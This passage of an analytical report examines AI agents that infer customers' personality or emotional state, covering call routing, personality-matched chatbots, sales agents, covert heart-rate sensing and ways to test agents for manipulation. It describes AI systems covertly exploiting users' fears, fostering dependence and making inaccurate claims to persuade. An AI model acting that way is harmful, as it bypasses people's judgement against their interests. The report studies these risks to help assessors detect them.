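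Hill and colleagues compared four conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had these instructions with four in which it did not. Other copies of the model gave the replies 76.7 per cent of the available points with the instructions and 48.9 per cent without. This is weak evidence, because no people took part and only the copies scoring the instructed replies had seen the instructions. The simulated user also objected to every answer, right or wrong. An agent that learns to apologise whenever a customer objects would apologise to Ines even for a correct diagnosis.

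Hill and colleagues cite research on robots in which reassurance reduced people's frustration, explanation improved their understanding, and the two together worked best. An agent can give both to every customer in two sentences.

For an angry customer, the timing of human help may matter more than the wording of an apology. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats from an August 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Some employees supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, while others handled everything themselves. The AI agent shortened the chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle.

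Employees preserved the quality of service when they took over problems the AI couldn't handle. They were less successful when they took over after software detected frustration, partly because they put less effort into those chats. Wang and colleagues recommend stepping in earlier. To do so, a company has to notice an emotion in the current chat, but it doesn't need a trait estimate or a stored profile.

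### Choosing who answers the phone

Call centres have used personality inference to decide which employee should take a call. Dix (2017), in *Using personality profiling to make call centers more efficient*, interviewed Andy Traba, a vice-president at Mattersight, which sold such a system. The software transcribed each call after it ended, estimated the caller's personality from the wording and stored the result with the phone number. When someone called again from that number, the software looked up the estimate in about 50 milliseconds and chose the available employee with the best record with similar callers.

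Mattersight used six personality styles from a model that Taibi Kahler developed in the 1970s. "Organizers", for example, want an efficient solution, while "connectors" care most about feelings. Because these styles are not the Big Five, the accuracy figures for Big Five inference don't show how well this system worked.

Routing can improve the average result even if no employee gets better at the job. Suppose that one employee solves 80 per cent of problems for both organizers and connectors. A second solves 85 per cent for organizers but only 60 per cent for connectors. One caller of each type is waiting. Sending the organizer to the second employee gives an average success rate of (85 + 80)/2 = 82.5 per cent, and the opposite pairing gives (80 + 60)/2 = 70 per cent. Random pairing averages 76.25 per cent. If the software pairs the callers correctly with probability q, its gain over random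 pairing is

6.25 × (2q − 1) percentage points.

The gain is 6.25 points if the estimates are perfect. It falls to 1.8 points at q = .646, the share of users that the probing GPT-4 chatbot placed on the correct side of the median, and to less than half a point at .537, the share for an ordinary help chatbot. Mattersight's estimates may have been better than either chatbot's because it could draw on earlier calls. But a company can use the same method with the type of problem, which callers can state themselves by pressing a key.

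Traba claimed improvements of 5 to 40 per cent in whatever the client wanted to improve, such as call length or sales. Smart Customer Service's *Mattersight Offers Call Routing with a Twist* repeats a company claim of 20 to 25 per cent. Mattersight measured the effect by switching its routing on and off every two hours for 30 to 60 days. This is a reasonable test of the whole system, but it can't show how much the personality data contributed, because the software combined it with demographic data and callers' past behaviour, according to a company press release (Mattersight, 2016).

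Traba also said that the company had styles for more than 100 million phone numbers and could apply what it learned from one client's calls to another client's callers. Someone calling a health insurer for the first time could therefore already have a profile from calls to a bank. Traba considered this acceptable because clients never saw the styles. The styles are also tied to phone numbers, so if Ines calls from her mother's phone, the system may choose an employee who suits her mother, Teresa.

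Some routing serves the company more openly. Bain's *AI Is Lifting Service Center Performance* describes software that rates each customer "for his or her value to the company". Such a system could send a customer who spends little to a less skilled employee, even if her problem is as urgent as a bigger spender's.

### IBM's Personality Insights

IBM sold a service called Personality Insights that other companies could build into their products. Developers submitted text such as emails, messages or social media posts, and the service returned estimates of the writer's personality traits. IBM shut it down in December 2021.

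In *Watson PI Deprecated*, Jones (2020) asked on IBM's user forum for more information about the decision to end Watson Personality Insights. Sean Sodha of IBM answered that the company was ending the product because it had been "a frozen service for several years". This business reason doesn't show that the estimates were poor or that IBM had ethical objections. Other companies continued to offer similar products. Another customer wrote that he had found some that did a better job, and Symanto, a competitor, advertised its own in *An Alternative to IBM Watson AI Personality Insights*.

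A company that switches suppliers needs to run new tests and set new cut-offs, as it would after changing models. Otherwise it may treat customers differently only because the supplier changed.

### Matching the chatbot to the buyer

Shumanov and Johnson (2021), in *Making conversations with chatbots more personalized*, tested personality matching on more than 57,000 chatbot interactions in which customers asked about mobile phone credit, account balances and bills. They wrote introverted and extraverted versions of the chatbot, which differed in vocabulary, and randomly gave each customer one of them. Sutcliffe (2024) describes their method in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*.

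A trained classifier estimated the customers' personalities only after the chats, using embeddings of the text to label each customer an introvert or an extravert. The chatbot never adapted to anyone, and some customers happened to get the version that matched them.

Matched customers had longer chats and bought more phone credit. However, Shumanov and Johnson say that matching increases purchases only in interactions involving "social gain", and that it helps most when an interaction is socially important. Buying credit to stay in touch with friends would plausibly qualify, but querying a bill or reporting a fault probably would not, so the result is a poor argument for matching in ordinary customer service.

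The order of events is another weakness. People may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary as they talk to it. If the classifier used the whole chat, customers who talked for longer would have been more likely to be classified as similar to the version of the chatbot they talked to. Long chats would then have caused the matches rather than resulting from them. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting users based on the message they wrote before the chatbot's first reply.

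Customers may not want a longer chat. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, most participants preferred the extraverted chatbot but wrote more words to the introverted one.

In *Birds of a feather flock together*, Jin and Eastin (2022) studied 291 people who used a chatbot that recommended products. People were more satisfied with the chatbot and found it friendlier when its level of extraversion matched their own, whether that was high or low. Those who were more satisfied and found it friendlier also tended to think better of the products and have a stronger intention to use the chatbot again. Participants reported their own extraversion, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot could infer it.

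This conflicts with the debates with GPT-5, in which introverts trusted the extraverted version more. People may want different things from a shop assistant and a debating partner. A better opinion of the products isn't necessarily good for the buyer, because the chatbot's manner doesn't affect how well a product works. Adverts matched to personality have also had uneven results. *Using AI predicted personality to enhance advertising effectiveness* (Shumanov, Cooper and Ewing, 2021) reports gains for most personality types, whereas *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found a gain for openness but none for neuroticism.

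### Selling without a personality estimate

AI agents can raise sales without inferring customers' personalities. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report experiments on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent compared with no live help. Sales rose because more people bought, not because orders were larger, and neither returns nor customer ratings got worse. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two consulted for it.

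*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Javo learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. The company claims Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with no agent, while returns, cancellations and complaints stayed level or fell slightly. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56 per cent for an agent running on GPT-5.2.

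Javo also asked about customers' needs before its first recommendation in 82 per cent of conversations, about as often as human sales staff and more often than the GPT-5.2 agent (61 per cent). This may partly explain Javo's sales, but the trial did not separately test the effect of asking.

These figures need an independent check. Tannenbaum also reports that Javo earned 16.9 per cent more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent. The GPT-5.2 agent would therefore have earned about 6 per cent less than no agent (1.10 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94), which is hard to reconcile with the gain that Fang and colleagues found from an older chatbot.

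Javo's training shows how an agent can learn to favour the seller's interests. The company taught it to prefer replies that came before a purchase, booking or enquiry over replies that came before the customer stalled or left. By that standard, telling Ines that she doesn't need a backup line would be a mistake. Other training examples taught Javo limits, such as not inventing discounts. A version trained without these examples scored slightly higher on a sales test (7.13 against 7.01 out of 10), so a company that looked only at that score would have chosen it. But it completed only 58 per cent of a set of retail service tasks, compared with 73 per cent for the version trained with them.

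### Who gains, the customer or the seller?

Companies and customers both benefit from good recommendations and quick repairs. But the figures companies usually report can improve while customers lose out, so each figure needs a second measurement alongside it.

| Reported result | How customers could still lose | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter chats | The agent ends the chat before solving the problem | Repeat contacts within seven days and total time to a solution |
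| Longer chats | The agent is slow or keeps people talking | Messages needed to solve the problem |
| Higher sales | People buy things they don't need | Returns, cancellations, complaints, and whether the product met the need the customer stated |
| Fewer refunds | The agent discourages valid claims | Share of valid claims that the company pays in full, and how quickly |
| Better ratings | A pleasant manner hides a wrong answer | Independent checks of the answers, and the share of customers who give a rating |

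Repeat contacts can cancel out the time saved by shorter chats. If a chat lasts d minutes and a share ρ of chats leads to another one about the same problem, a customer spends on average

d / (1 − ρ)

minutes on each problem, assuming that later chats are equally long and equally likely to fail. In the Alibaba data, the average chat lasted 7.7 minutes and 43 per cent of chats led to a repeat contact, which gives 13.5 minutes. Suppose an adapted agent shortens each chat by a tenth. Customers save time only if the repeat rate stays below 1 − 0.9 × 0.57 = 48.7 per cent. Above that, the company can report faster chats while its customers spend longer getting help.

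Ratings need particular care in tests of personality matching. Customers rated only 17 per cent of the Alibaba chats. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* also cites an experiment in which users' extraversion and agreeableness predicted their ratings better than the chatbot's behaviour did. The chatbot used the same five sentences with everyone, so its behaviour could have made little difference to the ratings. Still, the result fits the concern that well-matched users in the New York experiment may simply have been people who like any chatbot.

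Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose Ines and a neighbour both lose their connection for three days and are due the same compensation. If the chatbot offers Ines less because it estimates that she is too agreeable to argue, the estimate has cost her money. An assessor can look for this by comparing refunds, prices and waiting times for customers who have the same claim but different inferred traits.

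### Asking customers how they want to be served

Before the repair starts, the chatbot could ask Ines whether she wants all the steps at once or one at a time. With only a conscientiousness score, the company would have to guess which she prefers.

Asking customers what manner they want can do better than inferring it, even if most don't answer. An ordinary help chatbot's estimates achieve only about 7 per cent of the benefit of perfect matching. If customers who don't answer get a standard manner, asking does better when more than about 7 per cent answer and know what they want. The threshold rises to 29 per cent if the chatbot probes for personality throughout the conversation.

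Those thresholds are not easy to reach. Traba put the average response rate to call centre surveys at 2 per cent, and the Alibaba customers' 17 per cent falls between the two thresholds. But both figures are for feedback given after the service. Customers have more reason to answer a question that affects the help they are about to get, provided it is short. *From Fixed to Flexible (2026)* describes a chatbot whose users can adjust eight dimensions of its personality during the conversation, but one is probably enough for a customer whose internet is down.

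Customers should have the option of talking to a person. Astvansh (2025) found in a retailer's chat data that customers prefer a human when they want detailed or sensitive information. A customer can ask for one directly. If the company estimates her personality instead, it may give her a better-matched chatbot when she wanted a person.

Inference has an advantage over asking when customers are too upset to answer or don't know what would help. Even then, the agent can start with its standard manner and respond to what happens in the chat. If Ines skips a step or asks what a router is, the agent can slow down and explain without deciding what sort of person she is.

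## Judging the risk of manipulation

A chatbot can sell Ines a backup line by answering her questions or by playing on her fears, and the sales figures will look the same. To tell the two apart, we need a definition of manipulation. To decide how much to worry, we also need evidence of how effective tailored persuasion is. For messages matched to inferred personality, that evidence is much weaker than the technique's reputation suggests. But most of it is about single messages, and a persuader has more opportunities to influence someone in a conversation.

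### When tailoring becomes manipulation

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from coercion, which removes a person's acceptable alternatives, and from persuasion, which appeals openly to their ability to deliberate. Tailoring alone doesn't make an argument manipulative. A teacher who uses football to explain probability to a football fan has tailored the lesson, but the fan can still check the calculations.

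Three tests help to place a particular case:

- Is the influence hidden? The agent may have an aim the person doesn't know about, or use a method they have no reason to suspect.
- Does it exploit a weakness? Fear, loneliness and time pressure can all lead to a decision that the merits of an offer would not.
- Does it work against the person's interests?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) identify manipulation by whether the influence is hidden, whether it is exploitative, and how closely it targets one individual. They don't require every feature to be present, and they assess separately whether the influence benefits the person.

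Keeping the person's interests separate makes sense, because an agent can manipulate someone for their own good. Frightening a man into taking the tablets he needs still bypasses his judgement. Hiding something is not always manipulative. If a chatbot shortens its sentences for a hurried customer without telling her, it hides its method but still gives her the same reasons. Exploiting a weakness is therefore closest to the definition of manipulation, while the person's interests show how much harm the manipulation does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition depends more on awareness, so even the shortened sentences would be a borderline case.

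In the covert version of Ines's chat, the company used its estimate of her neuroticism to sell her a backup line. If the line costs £12 a month and each of three failures a year costs her £30 in lost work, she pays £144 a year to avoid losing £90. The offer fails all three tests because she doesn't know about the estimate, the wording plays on her worry, and she ends up £54 worse off.

Now suppose the chatbot has asked Ines's permission and estimated only that she is highly conscientious. It tells her that the company earns money from the backup line and shows her the full calculation, in which the line pays for itself only if she has at least five failures a year. A customer it estimates to be less conscientious gets the same figures in two sentences. The company has still inferred a trait and tailored a sales message to it. But the chatbot hides nothing and gives Ines reasons that let her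 see she shouldn't buy.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, describe how the technique can be used either to show casino adverts to people with traits associated with pathological gambling or to offer professional advice to highly neurotic people who show early signs of depression. The casino adverts fail every test. The offer of help is harder to judge. It is probably in the person's interests, but its basis is hidden if she doesn't know why she is seeing it, and a clinic that sells unnecessary treatment could send the same message. Shen and colleagues add that a case is more serious if the person is vulnerable, has much less power than the persuader or can't undo the decision. The last condition applies to the gambler, who can't get back lost money, but not to Ines, who can cancel the backup line.

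A designer can check a tailored message for manipulation by adding an explanation of why it was tailored that way. A covert offer would no longer work if it included "You seem anxious, so I'm stressing how bad another failure would feel." Adding "You seem to like detail, so here is the full calculation" would not weaken an open offer.

But showing users an explanation may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three experiments (with 666, 432 and 669 participants) that used real political adverts from Facebook. Participants found adverts that matched their openness more persuasive than adverts that didn't, and a pop-up warning about possible targeting made no meaningful difference.

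### Evidence that matching works

Matz and colleagues ran the best-known field tests, using adverts that reached 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target users by personality, so the researchers targeted them by individual "Likes". For example, people who like "Stargate" tend to be introverted, and those who like "Making People Laugh" tend to be extraverted. Within each audience, some people saw an advert written for their type and others saw one written for the opposite type. One campaign sold beauty products to women and another promoted a crossword app.

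| Audience | Bought or installed after a matched advert | Bought or installed after a mismatched advert |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty shop) | 121 of 762,197 (0.016%) | 62 of 762,218 (0.008%) |
| Extraverts (beauty shop) | 117 of 814,308 (0.014%) | 90 of 791,270 (0.011%) |
| High openness (crossword app) | 140 of 29,277 (0.48%) | 149 of 27,763 (0.54%) |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 174 of 18,210 (0.96%) | 37 of 8,926 (0.41%) |

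Matched adverts for the beauty shop led to 54 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones (151 per million people, compared with 98), but no more clicks. Matched adverts for the crossword app led to 38 per cent more clicks and 31 per cent more installations. The widely quoted claim of "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases" comes from these results. The extra installations of the app came entirely from people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched advert, though that difference may be due to chance.

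Comparing matched adverts with mismatched ones also exaggerates the technique's benefit, because a company's realistic alternative is to show everyone one good advert. A third campaign, for a puzzle game, came closer to that comparison. Its audience was introverted on average, and 0.37 per cent of the people who saw a relaxed advert installed the game, compared with 0.32 per cent for the company's usual, more aggressive one. But nobody profiled individuals in that campaign. The company gained from knowing what its customers were like on average, which it could have learned from a survey.

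Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that these were not properly randomised experiments. Within each audience, adverts were allocated by Facebook's software, which is designed to show them to the people most likely to respond. Those who saw the matched advert may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to personality. In the low-openness audience, for instance, the matched crossword advert reached twice as many people as the mismatched one. There is no obvious reason why the software would have found better customers for the matched advert in both beauty-shop audiences, but only random assignment could rule that out.

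Language models have since made it easy to write a version of a message for every type of person. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, describe seven experiments from 2024 in which Matz and other researchers had ChatGPT write adverts, political appeals and health messages for particular psychological profiles. People found the matched messages more persuasive, most clearly for extraversion and openness, and in some cases were willing to pay more for the product. Eder and colleagues cite a similar result from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky for political adverts, though the effects on individuals were small. In Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, the researchers explain that they asked ChatGPT to rephrase neutral public health messages for people high or low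 in openness.

Xu and colleagues found that the success of matching a message to someone's personality depends on what the model changes in the message. In their first experiment, GPT-4 wrote smartwatch adverts and flu vaccination messages for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching worked only for vaccination messages matched on conscientiousness, one of the four combinations of topic and trait. In the smartwatch advert for open people, GPT-4 called the watch "a timepiece of art" and wrote little about what it does, but participants as a whole preferred the practical version.

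In the second experiment, the researchers told the model to mention the same features in every version and vary only the style. Matching worked for several traits and topics. This method also makes manipulation less likely, since everybody gets the same facts. But participants in both experiments only compared pairs of messages, and preferring a message is very different from buying a watch.

The broadest support comes from research on motives. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on messages that matched people's goals, needs, values or similar concerns. For example, an appeal for volunteers might promise useful contacts to one person and stress the benefits to society to another. Matching increased persuasion, with an average effect of r = .20. If responses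 follow a bell curve, someone who saw a matched message would be more persuaded than someone who saw the comparison message about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

Personality inference will probably achieve less than that. The effect was larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, as the mismatched Facebook adverts did. It was also larger when researchers matched messages to the situation rather than to differences between people, and when they created a motive instead of measuring an existing one. An agent that infers traits has to match messages to differences between people, and it has to guess those differences. Other kinds of message matching usually have effects below .10.

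### Evidence that it adds little

*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) examined both inferring personality from digital traces and tailoring messages to it. Across 41 studies, the traces predicted only about 5 per cent of the variance in personality, and the tailored messages had a negligible effect on behaviour. When the researchers controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the combined effect approached zero. Reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous the research was, not on the type of model or data, so there is good reason to distrust a vendor's figures from a loosely designed test.

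This finding and the .20 for motives can both be right. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues counted changes in attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and people often like a message without acting on it. They also included many motives that are not personality traits. The estimate of 5 per cent may be a little low. *Digital data and personality* pooled 42 studies of computer predictions and found a correlation of .30, or 9 per cent of the variance. The difference matters little in practice, because a program that sorts people into high and low halves on a trait would be right about 60 per cent of the time instead of 57.

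The largest experiments with conversational AI also found that personal information added little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on facts about participants such as age, gender and party. This information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no way of using it added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.29 points. No model received participants' personality scores, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about psychological targeting.

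In a well-known 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which favours personalisation, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had information about its opponent. That information was demographic, as Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensed but Not Told*, so this result isn't about personality either. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared language models with people and found the two about equally persuasive overall. Salvi's was the only one of the seven that used personalisation.

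Studies are also hard to compare because "personalisation" means several things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes messages that signal they are meant for the user, messages that give people feedback about themselves, and messages whose content fits what drives the behaviour. An advert can do any of these without a personality estimate. Yeo, Chu and Li's *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (2025) pooled 53 experiments on personalised adverts in general. Randhawa's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* describes the adverts' advantage as slight.

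Simple facts about people may be enough for a campaign to tailor its messages. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes research in which adverts tailored to one attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single most promising advert. Campaigns often know such attributes already, so they need to know what targeting by personality would add. *AI meets politics* (2026) compares AI-written political messages targeted by personality with messages targeted by age or political orientation in 15 countries.

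### From a trait estimate to extra sales

The gain from targeting follows the same formula as the gain from call routing. If a matched message raises the purchase rate by d, a mismatched one lowers it by d and the program classifies a share p of people correctly, the average change is

(2p − 1)d.

If 2.0 per cent of people buy a product after a neutral message, 2.2 per cent after a matched one and 1.8 per cent after a mismatched one, d is 0.2 percentage points. The 5 per cent of variance that Perla and colleagues report corresponds to a p of .57, so out of a million people, 570,000 get the matched message and make 12,540 purchases, and 430,000 get the mismatched one and make 7,740. The total is 20,280 purchases, or 2.028 per cent, compared with 20,000 for the neutral message.

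| Source of the trait estimate | p | Purchase rate | Extra purchases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help chatbot | .537 | 2.015% | 148 |
| Digital traces, 5% of variance | .57 | 2.028% | 280 |
| Digital traces, 9% of variance | .60 | 2.040% | 400 |
| Chatbot that probes for personality | .646 | 2.058% | 584 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 2.200% | 2,000 |

At p = .57, the company gets 14 per cent of the gain it would get from perfect knowledge. Targeting loses money if a mismatched message does more than about 1.33 times as much damage as a matched one does good, because 57 people are matched for every 43 mismatched (57 ÷ 43).

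The formula can also test whether the beauty-shop result is plausible. Suppose a neutral advert would have produced about 124 sales per million people, halfway between the matched and mismatched adverts, so that matching gained about 27 sales per million. At p = .57, d would have to be about 190 per million, and people who saw a truly mismatched advert would have made fewer than zero purchases. Since that is impossible, either the researchers identified at least 61 per cent of people correctly from their Likes, or some of the gain came from something else, such as chance or the way Facebook delivered the adverts. Accuracy of 61 per cent is possible, because the researchers picked Likes typical of very introverted or very extraverted people.

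Small effects are hard to detect. By the same calculation as for the companion trial, a company would need about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.028 per cent. A study with a few thousand participants that finds no effect therefore can't rule out one of this size, and a company with a few thousand customers can't tell whether its targeting works.

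### Why a small average can still matter

A rise of 0.028 percentage points is negligible for any one person, but among 50 million customers it means 14,000 extra purchases. If each brings in £20 of profit, the company earns £280,000 more. A language model can write the different versions for very little, and the company can repeat the campaign every month. The same calculation applies to an online casino, except that the extra purchases are then mostly losses for the people who make them.

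The effect on a few people may also be much larger than the average. Suppose that all 280 extra purchases per million come from the most susceptible 1 per cent. That group has 10,000 members, so their purchase rate rises from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. The research described here doesn't show that the effects are concentrated in this way, but we can't rule it out from an average. For a product that can do serious harm, an assessor should look at the results for the people it could harm most.

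A sceptic could argue that personality is the wrong thing to worry about, because other methods of persuasion are stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model on successful persuasion, or having it fill its messages with claims, increased its persuasiveness more than giving it information about its audience. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 per cent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

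False claims can be manipulative even if the agent knows nothing about the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts misrepresenting information to get around a person's informed reasoning as one form of manipulation, alongside exploiting their biases. So if a company stops its chatbot from inferring personality but rewards it for every sale, the chatbot may still mislead customers to sell more.

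### What a conversation adds

Talking to a model changes people's minds more than reading a message from it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Both models are now old, and the researchers found that larger models tend to be more persuasive, so current ones may well persuade people more effectively.

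One likely reason is that an agent in conversation can respond to objections as they come up. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a model defends protest to someone who complains that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model infers that this person cares about practical effects, so it stops arguing from abstract principles and explains what protest achieves. It learned what works on this person from a single remark, so a personality score might have added nothing.

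A company can also train an agent to adjust in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. If a company instead chose the replies most likely to lead to a sale, such a system could learn to use a customer's loneliness or worry without anyone telling it to, and without ever storing a personality trait.

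An agent that talks to someone repeatedly can shift their opinion more than it could in one conversation. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves their opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift lasts until the next. The total shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7. This is a rough upper guide, because people who have already moved may have less far to go. If the conversations are closer together, less of the effect fades between them and the total can be higher.

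Some effects may not fade that fast. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions made people judge moral violations more leniently or more strictly, and that these shifts had grown two weeks later. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, which suggests that most of them didn't notice the attempt to influence them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists persuasion over many sessions among the risks that a single-session test can miss.

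People also come to feel closer to an agent they use often, whether or not it adapts to them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that knew nothing about them, one that remembered their earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a survey of their life and psychological characteristics. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Personalisation did have some effect on how they sought advice and shared information.

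An agent with one fixed personality can therefore also gain influence over its regular users. This matters most for companions. After six months of daily talk, Teresa may take her robot's advice because she is used to trusting it, and a company that then has the robot recommend a paid service is using that trust. An agent can also strengthen trust by agreeing with the user, as in the debates with GPT-5.

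A trait estimate could still give such an agent a better excuse for encouraging someone to rely on it. Shen and colleagues imagine a lonely user whose chatbot has a hidden instruction to increase dependence. The chatbot offers to be the one place the user comes to, "since I know you're really introverted". The remark sounds considerate, but it uses the trait to discourage the user from seeking human company. An honest companion that knew the same trait might suggest meeting one friend instead of going to a party.

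Researchers do not yet know whether personality affects how people respond to persuasion over several sessions. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this by linking more than 30,000 turns of persuasive conversation to participants' psychological profiles and to measures taken after each session.

### Hidden sensing of heart rate and pupils

An agent can adapt to a person's current feelings as well as their personality. Wei and colleagues tested a chatbot that did this covertly. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 wore a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a topic such as education or social media.

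In two of the four conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupils varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor the instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it used the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people's opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. Sensing was associated with an additional shift of 0.57 points on a 7-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

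After the researchers told participants about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but they found no matching decline in how far opinions moved. If that holds in larger studies, people who know about the sensing may find the chatbot's arguments less persuasive but still be swayed by them. One participant said that even after hearing about the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

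The experiment has several weaknesses:

- Twenty-four people recruited through university channels are too few for precise estimates, and the confidence interval for the opinion shift almost reaches zero.
- Each person discussed a different topic in each conversation, and some topics may have been easier to argue about.
- The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice may explain part of what changed afterwards.
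- The sensing version had additional instructions as well as additional data. It also asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68 per cent of its replies compared with 92 per cent. People may simply have found plain statements more convincing.

To find out whether the signals themselves matter, researchers could give a third group of chatbots the same instructions but another person's heart rate. If those chatbots were just as persuasive, the gain in persuasiveness would come from the instructions. Wei and colleagues don't claim that the model recognised emotions correctly.

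This evidence is about passing states, not traits, and it can't show that personality inference makes an agent more persuasive. But it suggests that a rule against storing personality profiles would still allow some covert adaptation, because a system could read the user's state, use it in the next sentence and then delete it. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how the agent uses the information. Slowing down for someone who is stressed gives them a better chance to think, while choosing that moment to ask for a decision takes advantage of the stress.

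### Testing an agent for manipulation

Shen and colleagues' results suggest that searching an agent's transcripts for manipulative language isn't enough to check it for manipulation. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on whether to start investing. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, some had one that was good for the user, and others had none. People rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four existing automated methods for judging manipulation or persuasion failed to track how much people's beliefs changed.

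Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which an agent given only a hidden aim was nearly as effective at steering people towards harmful options as one given explicit psychological tactics. An assessor should therefore find out what the company rewards the agent for and who else shapes its advice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that advertisers, platform operators and tool providers can influence an agent through contracts and default settings, even if nobody intends to manipulate users.

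The assessor can then measure how tailoring affects people's decisions. The trial should randomly assign customers to a tailored or an untailored agent, give both agents the same facts and prices, and include people who would be better off without the product. Suppose each agent serves 1,000 customers who would benefit from a backup line and 1,000 who would lose money on it. The untailored agent sells the line to 100 of the first group and 20 of the second. If the tailored agent sells it to 120 and 20, tailoring has helped more people find something useful. If the tailored agent sells it to 120 and 60, tailoring has added 20 buyers who gain and 40 who lose money, but the company's sales report will show only that sales rose.

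As a further check, the company could let customers judge the sale themselves. A month after the purchase, it could tell them which estimate it used and how that changed the offer, then let them cancel free of charge. It should give buyers who had the untailored agent the same chance to cancel, since some people cancel anyway. If noticeably more of the tailored agent's customers cancel, the agent was probably selling them something they wouldn't have chosen with the full facts. A low cancellation rate is weaker evidence that the sales were fair, because people forget to cancel, put it off or defend a choice they have already made.

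## Limiting what a conversation reveals and what is stored

A company can't exploit an estimate that it never made or no longer has. In the covert version of Ines's chat, she never called herself anxious, but the program estimated that she was high in neuroticism based on how she described a broken internet connection. She couldn't decline to reveal this the way she could have declined to give her income or date of birth.

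### What ordinary wording gives away

People can decide whether to state a fact, but they can't easily see what the rest of their words imply. What a model can infer from a remark depends on what other people have revealed. If many people have revealed both how they talk and where they live, a model can learn the connection and use it to infer where someone lives from how she talks, even if she never says. A better model may later infer more from the same transcript.

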